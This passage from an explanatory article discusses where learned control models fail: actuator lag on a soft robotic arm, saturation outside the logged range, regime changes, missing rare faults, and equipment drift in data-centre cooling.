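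The polynomial model assumes that the target moves slowly compared with the arm's swings. The ratio of target speed to swing speed was 0.1 for the figure of eight and the slowest square, and 0.8 for the fastest square, where the error was slightly higher. The valves also lagged about 0.3 seconds behind their commands, and the fastest target moved about 26 millimetres in that time. The reported errors don't include this delay because they measure only the tip's distance from the path.

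### Outside the range of the log

A model fitted to a short log can fail when the equipment reaches a limit. If a valve is fully open, a command to open it further has no effect, but a linear model still predicts more cooling. Luo and colleagues found smaller savings in hot weather and at high loads, and suggest that the controller had fewer options because the equipment was running close to capacity.

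Some changes require a different model. In cold weather, some cooling plants switch off their chillers and let the outside air cool the water, which changes both the available actions and their effects. The soft arm moved freely during data collection, so its model contains no information about what happens when the arm pushes against an object. Kaundinya and colleagues mention surgery and handling objects as future applications, both of which involve contact.

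Rare faults are likely to be missing from the log. If a fan fails once a year on average, a three-hour log has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of including a failure. Replanning can partly compensate by running the other fans harder, but the model will still predict that the broken fan responds to commands.

Equipment also changes over time. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it after cleaning, and that temperature sensors slowly drift. They retrained their networks every day and kept exploring. Lazic and colleagues updated their model during operation only when a prediction was off by more than twice the usual error, so that data from steady operation would not outweigh the exploration data. They note that long-term use might require new rounds of exploration, which they did not test.
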